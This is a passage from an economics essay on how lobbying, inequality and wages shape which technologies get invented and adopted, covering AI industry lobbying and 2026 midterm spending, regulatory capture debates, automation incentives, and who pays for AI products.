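Comin and Hobijn relied on the fact that only some new technologies threaten an existing industry. The telephone threatened telegraph companies, for example, while X-ray machines threatened hardly anyone. They also measured features of each country's political institutions that should make it easier or harder for an industry to get a rival technology blocked.

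Suppose bad institutions delay X-ray machines by five years and telephones by eight. Discouraged investment and other general effects of bad institutions should delay both technologies, so they could explain the first five years. The telephone's extra three years suggest that someone was obstructing it. Comin and Hobijn found this kind of difference for every relevant institutional feature they examined, and concluded that lobbies are an important barrier to new technology.

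The method is clever, but factors other than lobbying could produce the same difference. Even if nobody lobbied, a company that already owns telegraph lines may keep using them because they still work, and may keep them longer in a country where bad institutions make borrowing expensive. The study also measures how fast technologies spread, not which ones people invent, although an inventor who expects a ban or a special tax has less reason to start.

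### Whether policy follows the affluent

Lobbying and campaign money may matter less than they seem to if governments would generally do what richer citizens want anyway. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

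Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. After they accounted for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference to whether the government adopted a change.

Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, pointed out that the correlation between the groups' views was 0.78, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found only 185 proposals, about a tenth of the total, that a majority of one group supported and a majority of the other opposed. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%, a difference small enough to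 be due to chance.

Counting wins can mislead because most proposals fail whoever supports them, so the group that opposes more changes will win more often. Gilens had raised this problem earlier, and Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) repeated it. Suppose the rich and the middle class disagree on 100 proposals, with the rich supporting 40 and the middle class supporting the other 60. If the government adopts 30% of each set at random, the rich get 12 changes they wanted and block 42 they didn't, so they win 54 times out of 100 without any influence. If the rich instead supported most of the proposals, counting wins could hide real influence. A result of 53% to 47% therefore doesn't prove that the two groups have equal power.

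In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), an exchange on a Columbia University statistics blog, the political scientist Peter Enns argued that there is no evidence that policymakers ignore average citizens and strong evidence that policy responds to the public. The blog's author accepted that the surveys don't capture the views of "the actual rich". Someone at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a dentist than a billionaire, so these studies can't show how much influence large donors have.

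Researchers have since found that policy leans towards affluent citizens in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden as well. Election campaigns cost less in those countries and public money covers a larger share of the cost, so campaign donations are probably not the only cause. Other possible causes are that politicians tend to be affluent themselves and that affluent people vote more.

Pollsters rarely ask about the rules that matter most to inventors, such as patent length or the design of research grants. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), argued that businesses usually win on technical subjects that voters ignore, and often lose once voters start to care. If he is right, money has more influence over patent terms than over anything that becomes an election issue. Artificial intelligence (AI) became an election issue in the United States in 2025 and 2026.

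### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

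These figures come from reports that companies must file every quarter. The reports list the amount spent, the bills concerned and the agencies contacted, but companies don't have to state which side they took. The totals also cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta and Google lobby on many issues besides AI.

Adding up companies' lobbying spending can be misleading, because companies often want opposite things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to Parekh (2026), in the investor's newsletter *AI*, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took opposite sides on China and open-source AI throughout 2026. If the two companies each spent $3 million lobbying on the same bill, the total would be $6 million, but their efforts might cancel out.

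### The failed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors had argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold the industry back. In the Senate, the bill's supporters tied the ban to federal money for broadband and briefly agreed to shorten it to five years. State officials from both parties and groups concerned about children's safety objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

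The vote was a clear defeat for the companies, but the Senate was less united than the result suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once the ban was certain to fail.

In August 2025 investors and OpenAI's president started Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports light regulation and a single national standard to override state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by the end of the year both California and New York had passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models.

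Supporting a president doesn't guarantee control over what he does either. According to a Politico report described in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation plans were complaining by June 2026 that his improvised controls on their models were worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

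American super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) instead counts what AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, including non-profits that don't name their donors, and reports a total of more than $180 million. Some of those donations went unspent.

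The money came from two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money not be used for elections.

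| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | No figure | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | No figure | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
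| Nebraska, Senate | No figure | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The New York primary was the most expensive contest for both networks. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who shared its views.

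In South Carolina, the industry's support may have hurt its candidate. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" when many voters were angry about data centres. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress.

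A political committee's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the committee can choose races that are already decided. Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

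A donor can also gain from backing a candidate who is sure to win, because the winner may be grateful and return a phone call. A network that defeats one legislator may also frighten others whose races it never spent money on. The founders of Leading the Future copied this strategy from Fairshake, whose influence depends heavily on lawmakers' fear of it. The effect should be that legislators decide not to write some AI bills, and those unwritten bills are very hard to count.

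The midterms still provide some evidence that money cannot simply buy AI policy. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reported that other rich donors and self-funded candidates also lost. A proposed wealth tax in California was a partial exception, as it was trailing in the count the day after the election.

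### Safety rules or regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when the companies a government is supposed to regulate shape the rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

This became the main charge against Amodei's proposals for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and wider control over the pace of development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block a model's training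 or release.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. He had objected to an earlier version in September, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). People who want more regulation also criticized the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because the companies had written the rules from the start.

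Sacks's question has a reasonable answer. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, and an agreement among rivals to slow down together might break competition law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits that week. That makes it less likely that the plan helps only Anthropic, but it could still help all the leading companies at the expense of smaller ones.

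Some of the proposals would favor large companies over small ones. Suppose that risk assessments and audits cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Unless the law exempts small companies or reduces what they pay, it would protect large ones from competition.

The waiting period, by contrast, could hurt the leading company more than anyone else, which is not what Stigler's theory predicts. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and its nearest rival finishes a similar one in April. With a 90-day wait, the leader can start using its model for research in April and the rival in July, so the gap is still three months. But if better models speed up research, the leader's advantage would have grown during those months without the wait.

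Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the limit, according to Parekh. This is some evidence that the company means what it says, though two weeks is a much smaller burden than 90 days. A company that feared its own technology and one that wanted to keep out competitors might both ask for audits. They would be more likely to disagree about an exemption for small companies, or about a rule that applied only to whichever company was ahead.

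## Low wages, scarce labour and the decision to automate

Inequality affects what labour costs as well as what people can buy. Cheap labour gives firms less reason to buy machines, so an unequal society may automate more slowly.

Suppose a machine costs $60,000, lasts ten years and does half of one worker's job. If a firm borrows the money at 5% interest and repays it in equal instalments over those ten years, the machine costs about $7,800 a year. It pays for itself where workers earn more than about $15,500 a year. Where they earn $10,000, it saves only $5,000 a year in wages, so the firm does better to keep the worker.

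For an inventor, the more useful figure is the most that a firm would pay for the machine:

| Worker's yearly wage | Yearly saving | Most a firm would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $38,600 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $77,200 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $154,400 |
| $150,000 | $75,000 | $579,100 |

If the machine costs $35,000 to make, its manufacturer can earn at most $3,600 on each one where wages are $10,000, but up to $42,200 where wages are $20,000. Doubling the wage multiplies the possible profit by almost twelve, so inventors could respond strongly to fairly small changes in pay.

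Sales in high-wage countries may cover the cost of developing a machine, which the manufacturer can then sell for less elsewhere. Employers in poor countries then get machines that nobody would have invented for them, much as African patients got HIV drugs developed for richer patients. The workers those machines replace may be worse off.

Comparing rich and poor countries is a weak test of this argument, because they differ in much besides wages. Credit, for example, is often expensive in poor countries. At 15% interest, the same machine would cost about $12,000 a year, and wages would have to exceed $23,900 for it to save money. Researchers have therefore looked for places that suddenly lost workers.

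### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the levees along the lower Mississippi broke in 145 places, and the river flooded 26,000 square miles. The region's cotton planters depended on black labourers and sharecroppers, who farmed a planter's land for a share of the crop. Planters kept this labour cheap partly through laws that, in much of the South, made it illegal to hire away another planter's workers or to be both jobless and homeless.

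The Red Cross housed displaced families in camps that local planters largely controlled. The National Guard whipped 21 black workers who tried to escape from one camp. Many families left for northern cities anyway.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with counties in the same state that had been similar before the flood. By 1930 the black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover. The flood reduced the value of farm equipment, but flooded counties had caught up with the others by 1930 and were well ahead by 1940. Their farms also became larger. An engineering magazine reported in November 1927 that "farm-machinery salesmen have been busy" in districts that most families had left.

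After the flood, farmers replaced their drowned mules and horses as well as their equipment, so the early recovery wasn't just a switch to modern machines. This is evidence against the idea that the flood had this effect only because farmers replaced ruined equipment with newer models, and not because they lost workers. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar change after 1927.

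Mechanisation took decades. Flooded counties had only about 0.04 more tractors per farm than other counties in 1940, but 0.62 more by 1970. The later figure is harder to attribute to the flood, because much else had changed in the South by then.

The population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because white people moved in. But planters lost a group of workers they could pay little and prevent from leaving. There are no county wage figures to show how much more the new workers cost, but the value of crops per person rose, which fits with more expensive labour.

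Land values did not jump after the flood, which suggests that planters didn't expect to profit from mechanising. They had good reason to resist the change, because cheap labour suited them and their political power helped to keep it cheap.

### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964 the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, known as *braceros*, on short contracts. At the programme's height in the mid-1950s, almost half a million came each year. The Kennedy administration began to wind it down in 1962, and the Johnson administration closed it on 31 December 1964. Opponents of the programme expected that ending it would bring American farm workers more jobs and better pay.

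Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether farm wages rose after the United States stopped admitting Mexican farm workers known as braceros. They used government archives to count the braceros in each state, then compared states that had relied on them heavily, a little or not at all. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in 1955.

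Clemens and colleagues calculated that wages in a typical state that lost many braceros would have risen by about 12% if farmers had not changed how they farmed. Wages in these states rose no faster than in the others, and the number of American seasonal workers did not detectably rise either.

Farmers had adapted, most visibly with tomatoes. A machine that roughly doubled the harvest per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought it. California's growers adopted it as soon as the braceros left. Growers in Ohio, which the braceros' departure did not affect, made no such shift. No comparable machine existed for crops such as asparagus, strawberries and lettuce, and growers mostly produced less of them.

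The $60,000 machine helps explain why wages didn't rise. Once it is on sale, no firm will pay more than about $15,500 for work it can do. If some workers leave, firms buy more machines instead of raising pay for those who remain. Scarce labour can therefore speed up automation even when wages hardly change.

It seems unlikely that growers instead replaced many of the braceros with Mexicans working illegally in the first years, because more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning home, and arrests at the border did not rise much. Politicians from the states that used the most braceros supported the programme until it closed, which suggests that new machines did not end it by making growers stop lobbying for it.

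The evidence that wages did not rise is stronger than the evidence for why, because the clearest case of mechanisation compares one crop in two states. Clemens and colleagues also found evidence that farmers mechanised cotton harvesting and sugar beet fields sooner, but they called it suggestive.

### From buying machines to inventing them

After the flood and the end of the Bracero programme, farmers bought machines that already existed. Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to cause new inventions. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) uses patents to examine whether wages affect invention itself.

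They first had to decide which machinery patents were for automation. They searched the text of European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories where such terms were most common, and counted every patent in those categories as an automation patent. This gave them 3,236 firms that had filed such patents between 1997 and 2011.

The wages that matter to a firm making industrial robots are those its customers pay. Hémous and colleagues estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented before 1995, then combined these estimates with wage data from 41 countries. Suppose two German firms make robots, and France accounts for half of one firm's market and a tenth of the other's. If low-skill wages rise by 10% only in France, the average wage paid by customers rises by about 5% for the first firm and 1% for the second. The researchers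 tested whether firms like the first then file more automation patents than firms like the second.

When the wages their customers paid low-skilled workers rose by 1%, firms filed between 2% and 5% more automation patents. Their other machinery patents, such as those for saving energy, showed no clear response, so a general boom in demand for machinery is an unlikely explanation. Higher minimum wages were also associated with more automation patents.

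Higher pay for skilled workers had the opposite effect, and by a similar amount, probably because factories need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. The incentive to automate therefore depends on the gap between high and low pay. When Hémous and colleagues simulated a 10% reduction in that gap worldwide, automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points. More than half of that rise came from inventors building on one another's work. This is the most direct evidence that wage inequality slows the invention of automation technology.

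They also studied Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which made low-paid labour cheaper by lowering employers' costs and cutting benefits for the long-term unemployed. Foreign firms with a tenth of their market in Germany increased their automation patenting by about 27% less between 2005 and 2010 than firms with no market there.

A drop was expected, but this one is suspiciously large. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, that is a change of only about 1.2%, which should have reduced its automation patents by about 3%. Something else must have contributed to the drop, perhaps the recession that began in 2008.

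Hémous and colleagues cite two other studies that support the main result. Shmuel San (2023) found that after the Bracero programme ended, invention shifted towards the crops that needed the most labour. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) studied a policy that settled immigrants in particular parts of Germany, and found that places that gained workers produced fewer automation inventions.

### Paying people instead of machines at home

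Households also choose between people and machines. Someone who earns $60 an hour gains by paying a cleaner $15 an hour and spending that time at work. If cleaners cost $50 an hour, the same person might do the cleaning, or pay a lot for a machine to do it.

Mazzolari and Ragusa, in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, studied services that people could otherwise provide for themselves, such as cleaning, childcare, repairs and restaurant meals. In the United States, households headed by someone with a postgraduate education devoted 11% of their spending to these services, compared with 4.5% for households whose head had not finished high school. In 2005 the services employed about 25% of the lowest-paid tenth of workers and less than 2% of the highest-paid tenth.

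Mazzolari and Ragusa then compared cities between 1980 and 2005. Where the best-paid workers' share of wages grew faster, so did low-skill employment in these services. To check that falling pay at the bottom wasn't causing the result, they used only the part of the change in the top share that they could predict in advance. They estimated that this demand could account for about a third of the growth during the 1990s in low-skill service jobs among Americans without a college education.

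Greater inequality gives rich households more to spend on services and keeps those services cheap. Schumpeter made a similar point long ago when he remarked that electric light did little for people who could pay servants to look after their candles. But Mazzolari and Ragusa measured jobs and didn't look at inventions. They assumed that technology changes slowly in these services, and machines may be rare in childcare simply because it is hard to automate. Their study shows how inequality sustains low-paid service work, but it can't show that anyone would have invented a household robot sooner in a more equal society.

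### Who gains when firms automate

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models how automation affects the people who own the machines as well as workers. Many models of automation include only wages, so they show the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers widening but leave out the owners.

In a standard growth model, a new machine makes capital more profitable at first. People respond by saving and investing more, until the return falls back to its old level. Owners therefore gain nothing lasting in return per dollar. Moll and colleagues assumed instead that families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because an heir spends the money. Saving then never grows enough to bring the return all the way back down. In the simplest version of their model,

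return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × α

Automation raises α, the share of national income, after depreciation, that goes to owners of capital. This widens the gap between the return on wealth and the discount rate, which measures how impatient people are. The gap equals p × σ × α, where p is the chance each year that a household loses its fortune and σ measures how reluctant people are to let their spending vary over time. If p is 4% and σ is 2, raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 widens the gap from 1.6 percentage points to 2.4. Fortunes that survive then grow faster, and wealth becomes more concentrated. Part of the gain from automation goes to owners permanently, so the wages of displaced workers can stagnate or even fall.

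A fuller version of the model, which includes risky investments, comes closer to the inequality in real data. Moll and colleagues used it to simulate the automation of routine American jobs since 1980. In the simulation, their measure of inequality at the top rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about three-quarters of the increase that other economists have estimated from the data. This rise implies that the income needed to be in the top 0.1% would go from about 3.5 to about 4.5 times the income needed to be in the top 1%.

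Real returns have moved in the direction the model predicts. Moll and colleagues estimated that the return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest on government bonds has fallen. The size of automation's role is less certain, because they chose the amount of automation in the model to match the whole fall in labour's share of national income. If firms' growing market power caused some of that fall, the model's estimate of automation's effect is too high.

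Automation of low-paid work may also limit itself. If machines push a worker's wage down from $20,000 to $15,000, the next $60,000 machine is no longer worth buying. The income that goes to owners does not discourage further automation, and it adds to the spending power of the richest households.

### Whether firms automate too much

In the United States, the real wages of men with only a high school diploma fell by 6% between 1980 and 2017, but the number of industrial robots per thousand manufacturing workers rose from 2.5 in 1993 to 20 in 2019. This is surprising if low wages discourage automation, but machines may have caused some of the fall in wages, and they have also become cheaper and better. If the price of the $60,000 machine dropped to $50,000, it would be worth buying wherever wages were above $13,000.

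Taxes may also encourage firms to automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that US taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of labour income. The equivalent rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this fall came from more generous deductions for depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. According to Brookings' summary of the paper, the main target for reform is a rule that lets firms deduct much of a machine's cost immediately.

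Suppose a worker would do a job for $15,000 a year after tax, and a machine that can do half the job costs $7,800 a year. Without taxes, the worker's labour for that half costs $7,500, so the firm keeps the worker. With a 25% tax on labour, the firm must pay $20,000 for the worker to take home $15,000, so half the job costs $10,000. A 10% tax on the return from the machine raises its yearly cost by only about $200, to about $8,000. The firm now saves about $2,000 a year by automating, even though the machine costs $300 more before tax than the worker would have accepted for the same work.

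Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it displaces people without raising productivity much. They calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by about 4%, but the gain in welfare would be worth only 0.38% of consumption. So even on their figures, excess automation does fairly little harm to the economy as a whole, though it may do a great deal of harm to people without jobs.

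Acemoglu and colleagues treat supermarket self-checkout machines as replacing cashiers without making anyone more productive. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that this leaves out the useful things the cashiers can do instead. The objection is fair where displaced workers find other jobs quickly, since the machine is wasteful only if the cashier's freed time goes unused or to something less valuable. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low, which makes each lost job more harmful.

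Many economists would also reject such a high tax on capital. A common result in tax theory is that the best long-run rate is zero, because taxing capital discourages the investment that future wages depend on. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a different answer partly because they assume that saving responds only moderately to tax and that the government must balance its budget in every period, so it can't save up to pay for lower taxes later.

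Evidence from American counties also casts doubt on the charge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) of the rule on immediate deductions. Counties whose industries benefited more had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment than those that benefited less, with no change in wages. If cheap machines mainly destroyed jobs, employment should have fallen. But some of the extra jobs may have come from other counties, and the rule covers all kinds of equipment, including faster trucks and better drills, which can make workers more productive without replacing them.

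For that reason, Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish between taxing capital and taxing automation. If Congress couldn't change the other tax rates, they would favour a tax of about 10% on machines that take over tasks from people, which would raise employment by 1.1%. An official would have to decide which machines those are. A warehouse robot may both replace packers and create work for technicians. David Autor and colleagues have found that an invention can replace people in some occupations while helping those in others.

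The most common reply is that governments should let firms automate and use benefits and training to help the people who lose out. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, since in their main model there is no reason to discourage automation once other taxes are right. They make an exception for research, because inventors who work on replacing people are not working on tools that give people new and more productive things to do. A government might therefore want to support research on such tools even with an ideal tax system, though it would still be difficult to tell the two kinds of research apart.

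### High salaries as a target

Firms have less incentive to automate low-paid work than highly paid work because doing so saves them less in wages. A firm would pay fifteen times as much for a machine that did half the job of someone earning $150,000 as for one that did half the job of someone earning $10,000.

The patent evidence neither confirms nor contradicts this. Higher salaries for skilled workers led to fewer automation patents, but those patents were for factory machinery that skilled people operate. A machine that does the skilled work itself should become more valuable as their salaries rise. Hémous and colleagues left open how far rising pay for skilled workers explains the development of AI.

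How strongly inventors favour automating highly paid work should depend on what each copy of the invention costs. Suppose ten million people earn $15,000 a year and one million earn $150,000, so each group earns $150 billion in total. An invention that did half of either group's work would save employers $75 billion a year in wages. A machine that cost $7,000 a year per worker would leave a net saving of $5 billion for the low-paid group and $68 billion for the high-paid one. Software that cost $100 a year per worker would leave $74 billion and $74.9 billion. Low wages therefore protect workers much better against expensive machines than against cheap software.

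## Who pays for AI products and who uses them

Much like drug companies, AI companies spend a lot to develop a product and little to supply each additional customer. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and several times that developing future models. What these companies build should therefore depend heavily on who they expect to pay for it.

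### Businesses provide most of the revenue

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and OpenAI $10 billion between July and September 2026. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Anthropic includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's filings to investors, 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. Kahn described the customers who pay by use as businesses, but the split only reflects how people pay, since a lone programmer may pay by use and a company may buy 500 subscriptions.

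About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they provided 74% of its revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The average large customer paid about $2.2 million, and the average small one paid about $230. Some of the large customers are software companies that build Anthropic's models into their own products, so use of the models is less concentrated than spending on them.

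OpenAI depends more on consumers, but that is changing. Business customers' share of its revenue rose above half in the third quarter, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July.

Advertising and government contracts are much smaller sources of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, noted that Anthropic sells no advertising. OpenAI has only begun to test it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic now takes in nearly that much every day.

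Most AI revenue comes from businesses, so employers choose what most of the money buys. This doesn't show that AI mainly serves the rich. A company buys AI because it expects to save on wages or sell more, and a maker of cheap soap can have as much reason to buy it as a private bank.

### A few consumers spend most of the money

Consumer spending is also concentrated. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) uses YipitData's data on American consumers' card purchases. Moore did the analysis for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI companies. In August 2026, only 4.5% of US consumers were paying for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The share was 2.1% a year earlier, according to 赵's Chinese-language account of the findings, *a16z深度报告：AI付费市场，已出现不需要登上大众流量榜的生意*.

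Among people who pay for AI, the top 1% spend an average of $903 a month. Combining that with each group's share of spending gives rough averages for the others:

| Paying consumers | Share of spending | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19.5% | $903 |
| Top 10% | about half | about $230 |
| Bottom half | 16.6% | about $15 |

The top 1% increased their spending by 80% in 18 months, while the median payer kept spending about $25 a month, according to 凤凰网's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026).

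These figures rank people by what they spend on AI, not by income. The heaviest spenders mostly buy tools for coding, automation and design, and many probably earn money with those tools. A freelancer on $40,000 a year might spend $900 a month if it brings in $1,500 of extra work. The data are therefore good evidence that the market is concentrated among people who use AI for their jobs, but weak evidence that it is concentrated among the rich.

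New products have followed this spending to some extent. 赵 reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched 127 products in six months. Anthropic aimed almost all of its launches at professionals, and 7.3% of its paying consumers have chosen a plan costing $100 a month or more, compared with 1.1% of ChatGPT's. OpenAI's launches were broader and included tools for health, personal finance and finding a job.

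### Why so much AI is for programmers

Software is the clearest case where AI development might have followed purchasing power. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median pay of American software developers at about $133,000 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. But developers aren't the obvious first target if pay is all that matters. Multiplying the number of workers by median pay gives a rough idea of what employers spend on each occupation:

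| Occupation | Workers | Median pay | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 3.6 million | $103,000 | $370 billion |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $133,000 | $225 billion |
| Lawyers | 0.9 million | $151,000 | $130 billion |
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | $43,000 | $120 billion |

Managers cost employers more in total, and lawyers cost more each. Both do most of their work at a desk.

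In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) took more than 72,000 tasks from 43 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to measure AI systems, and matched them to American occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in programming and did not reflect where people work or where employers spend the most on pay.

The main rival explanation is that code is easy to check. Developers now train models partly by trial and error. A model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training strengthens whatever led to passing programs. Running the tests costs almost nothing, whereas paying a lawyer $200 an hour to spend half an hour checking each of 100,000 draft contracts would cost $10 million.

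Mathematics helps to separate the two explanations because answers are easy to check but few people pay for them. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This fits the explanation based on ease of checking much better than the one based on purchasing power, although the companies may also have wanted prestige or expected mathematical skill to carry over to paid work.

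Money still influences what becomes easy to check. A developer can hire experts to write tasks and grade the answers, and it has more reason to do this where the work is well paid. OpenAI did so for *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* tests AI on 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the sectors that contribute most to the US economy, then chose the desk jobs with the highest total pay in each. A developer that chose by need might have started with the jobs where poor countries have the fewest trained people.

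Programmers also build these systems and know their own work best, which fits Einiö and colleagues' finding that inventors tend to serve people like themselves. Coding probably came first mainly because code is easy to check. Pay seems to matter more for which jobs come next.

Demand from ordinary users doesn't explain the focus on coding. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic and found that only 4.2% of messages were about programming. Most were requests for practical advice, information or help with writing. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 found that coding made up about 44% of use by businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. The ChatGPT sample left out business plans, and Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the true difference is smaller. Still,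 a company that set its priorities by number of users would put less effort into coding than one that set them by revenue.

### Use in rich and poor countries

The same Anthropic report compared countries by their use of Claude relative to their working-age population. A value of 1 means that a country's share of use equals its share of the working-age population.

| Country | Use of Claude relative to population |
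|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Across all countries, 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person, so use is very unequal, but less so than income.

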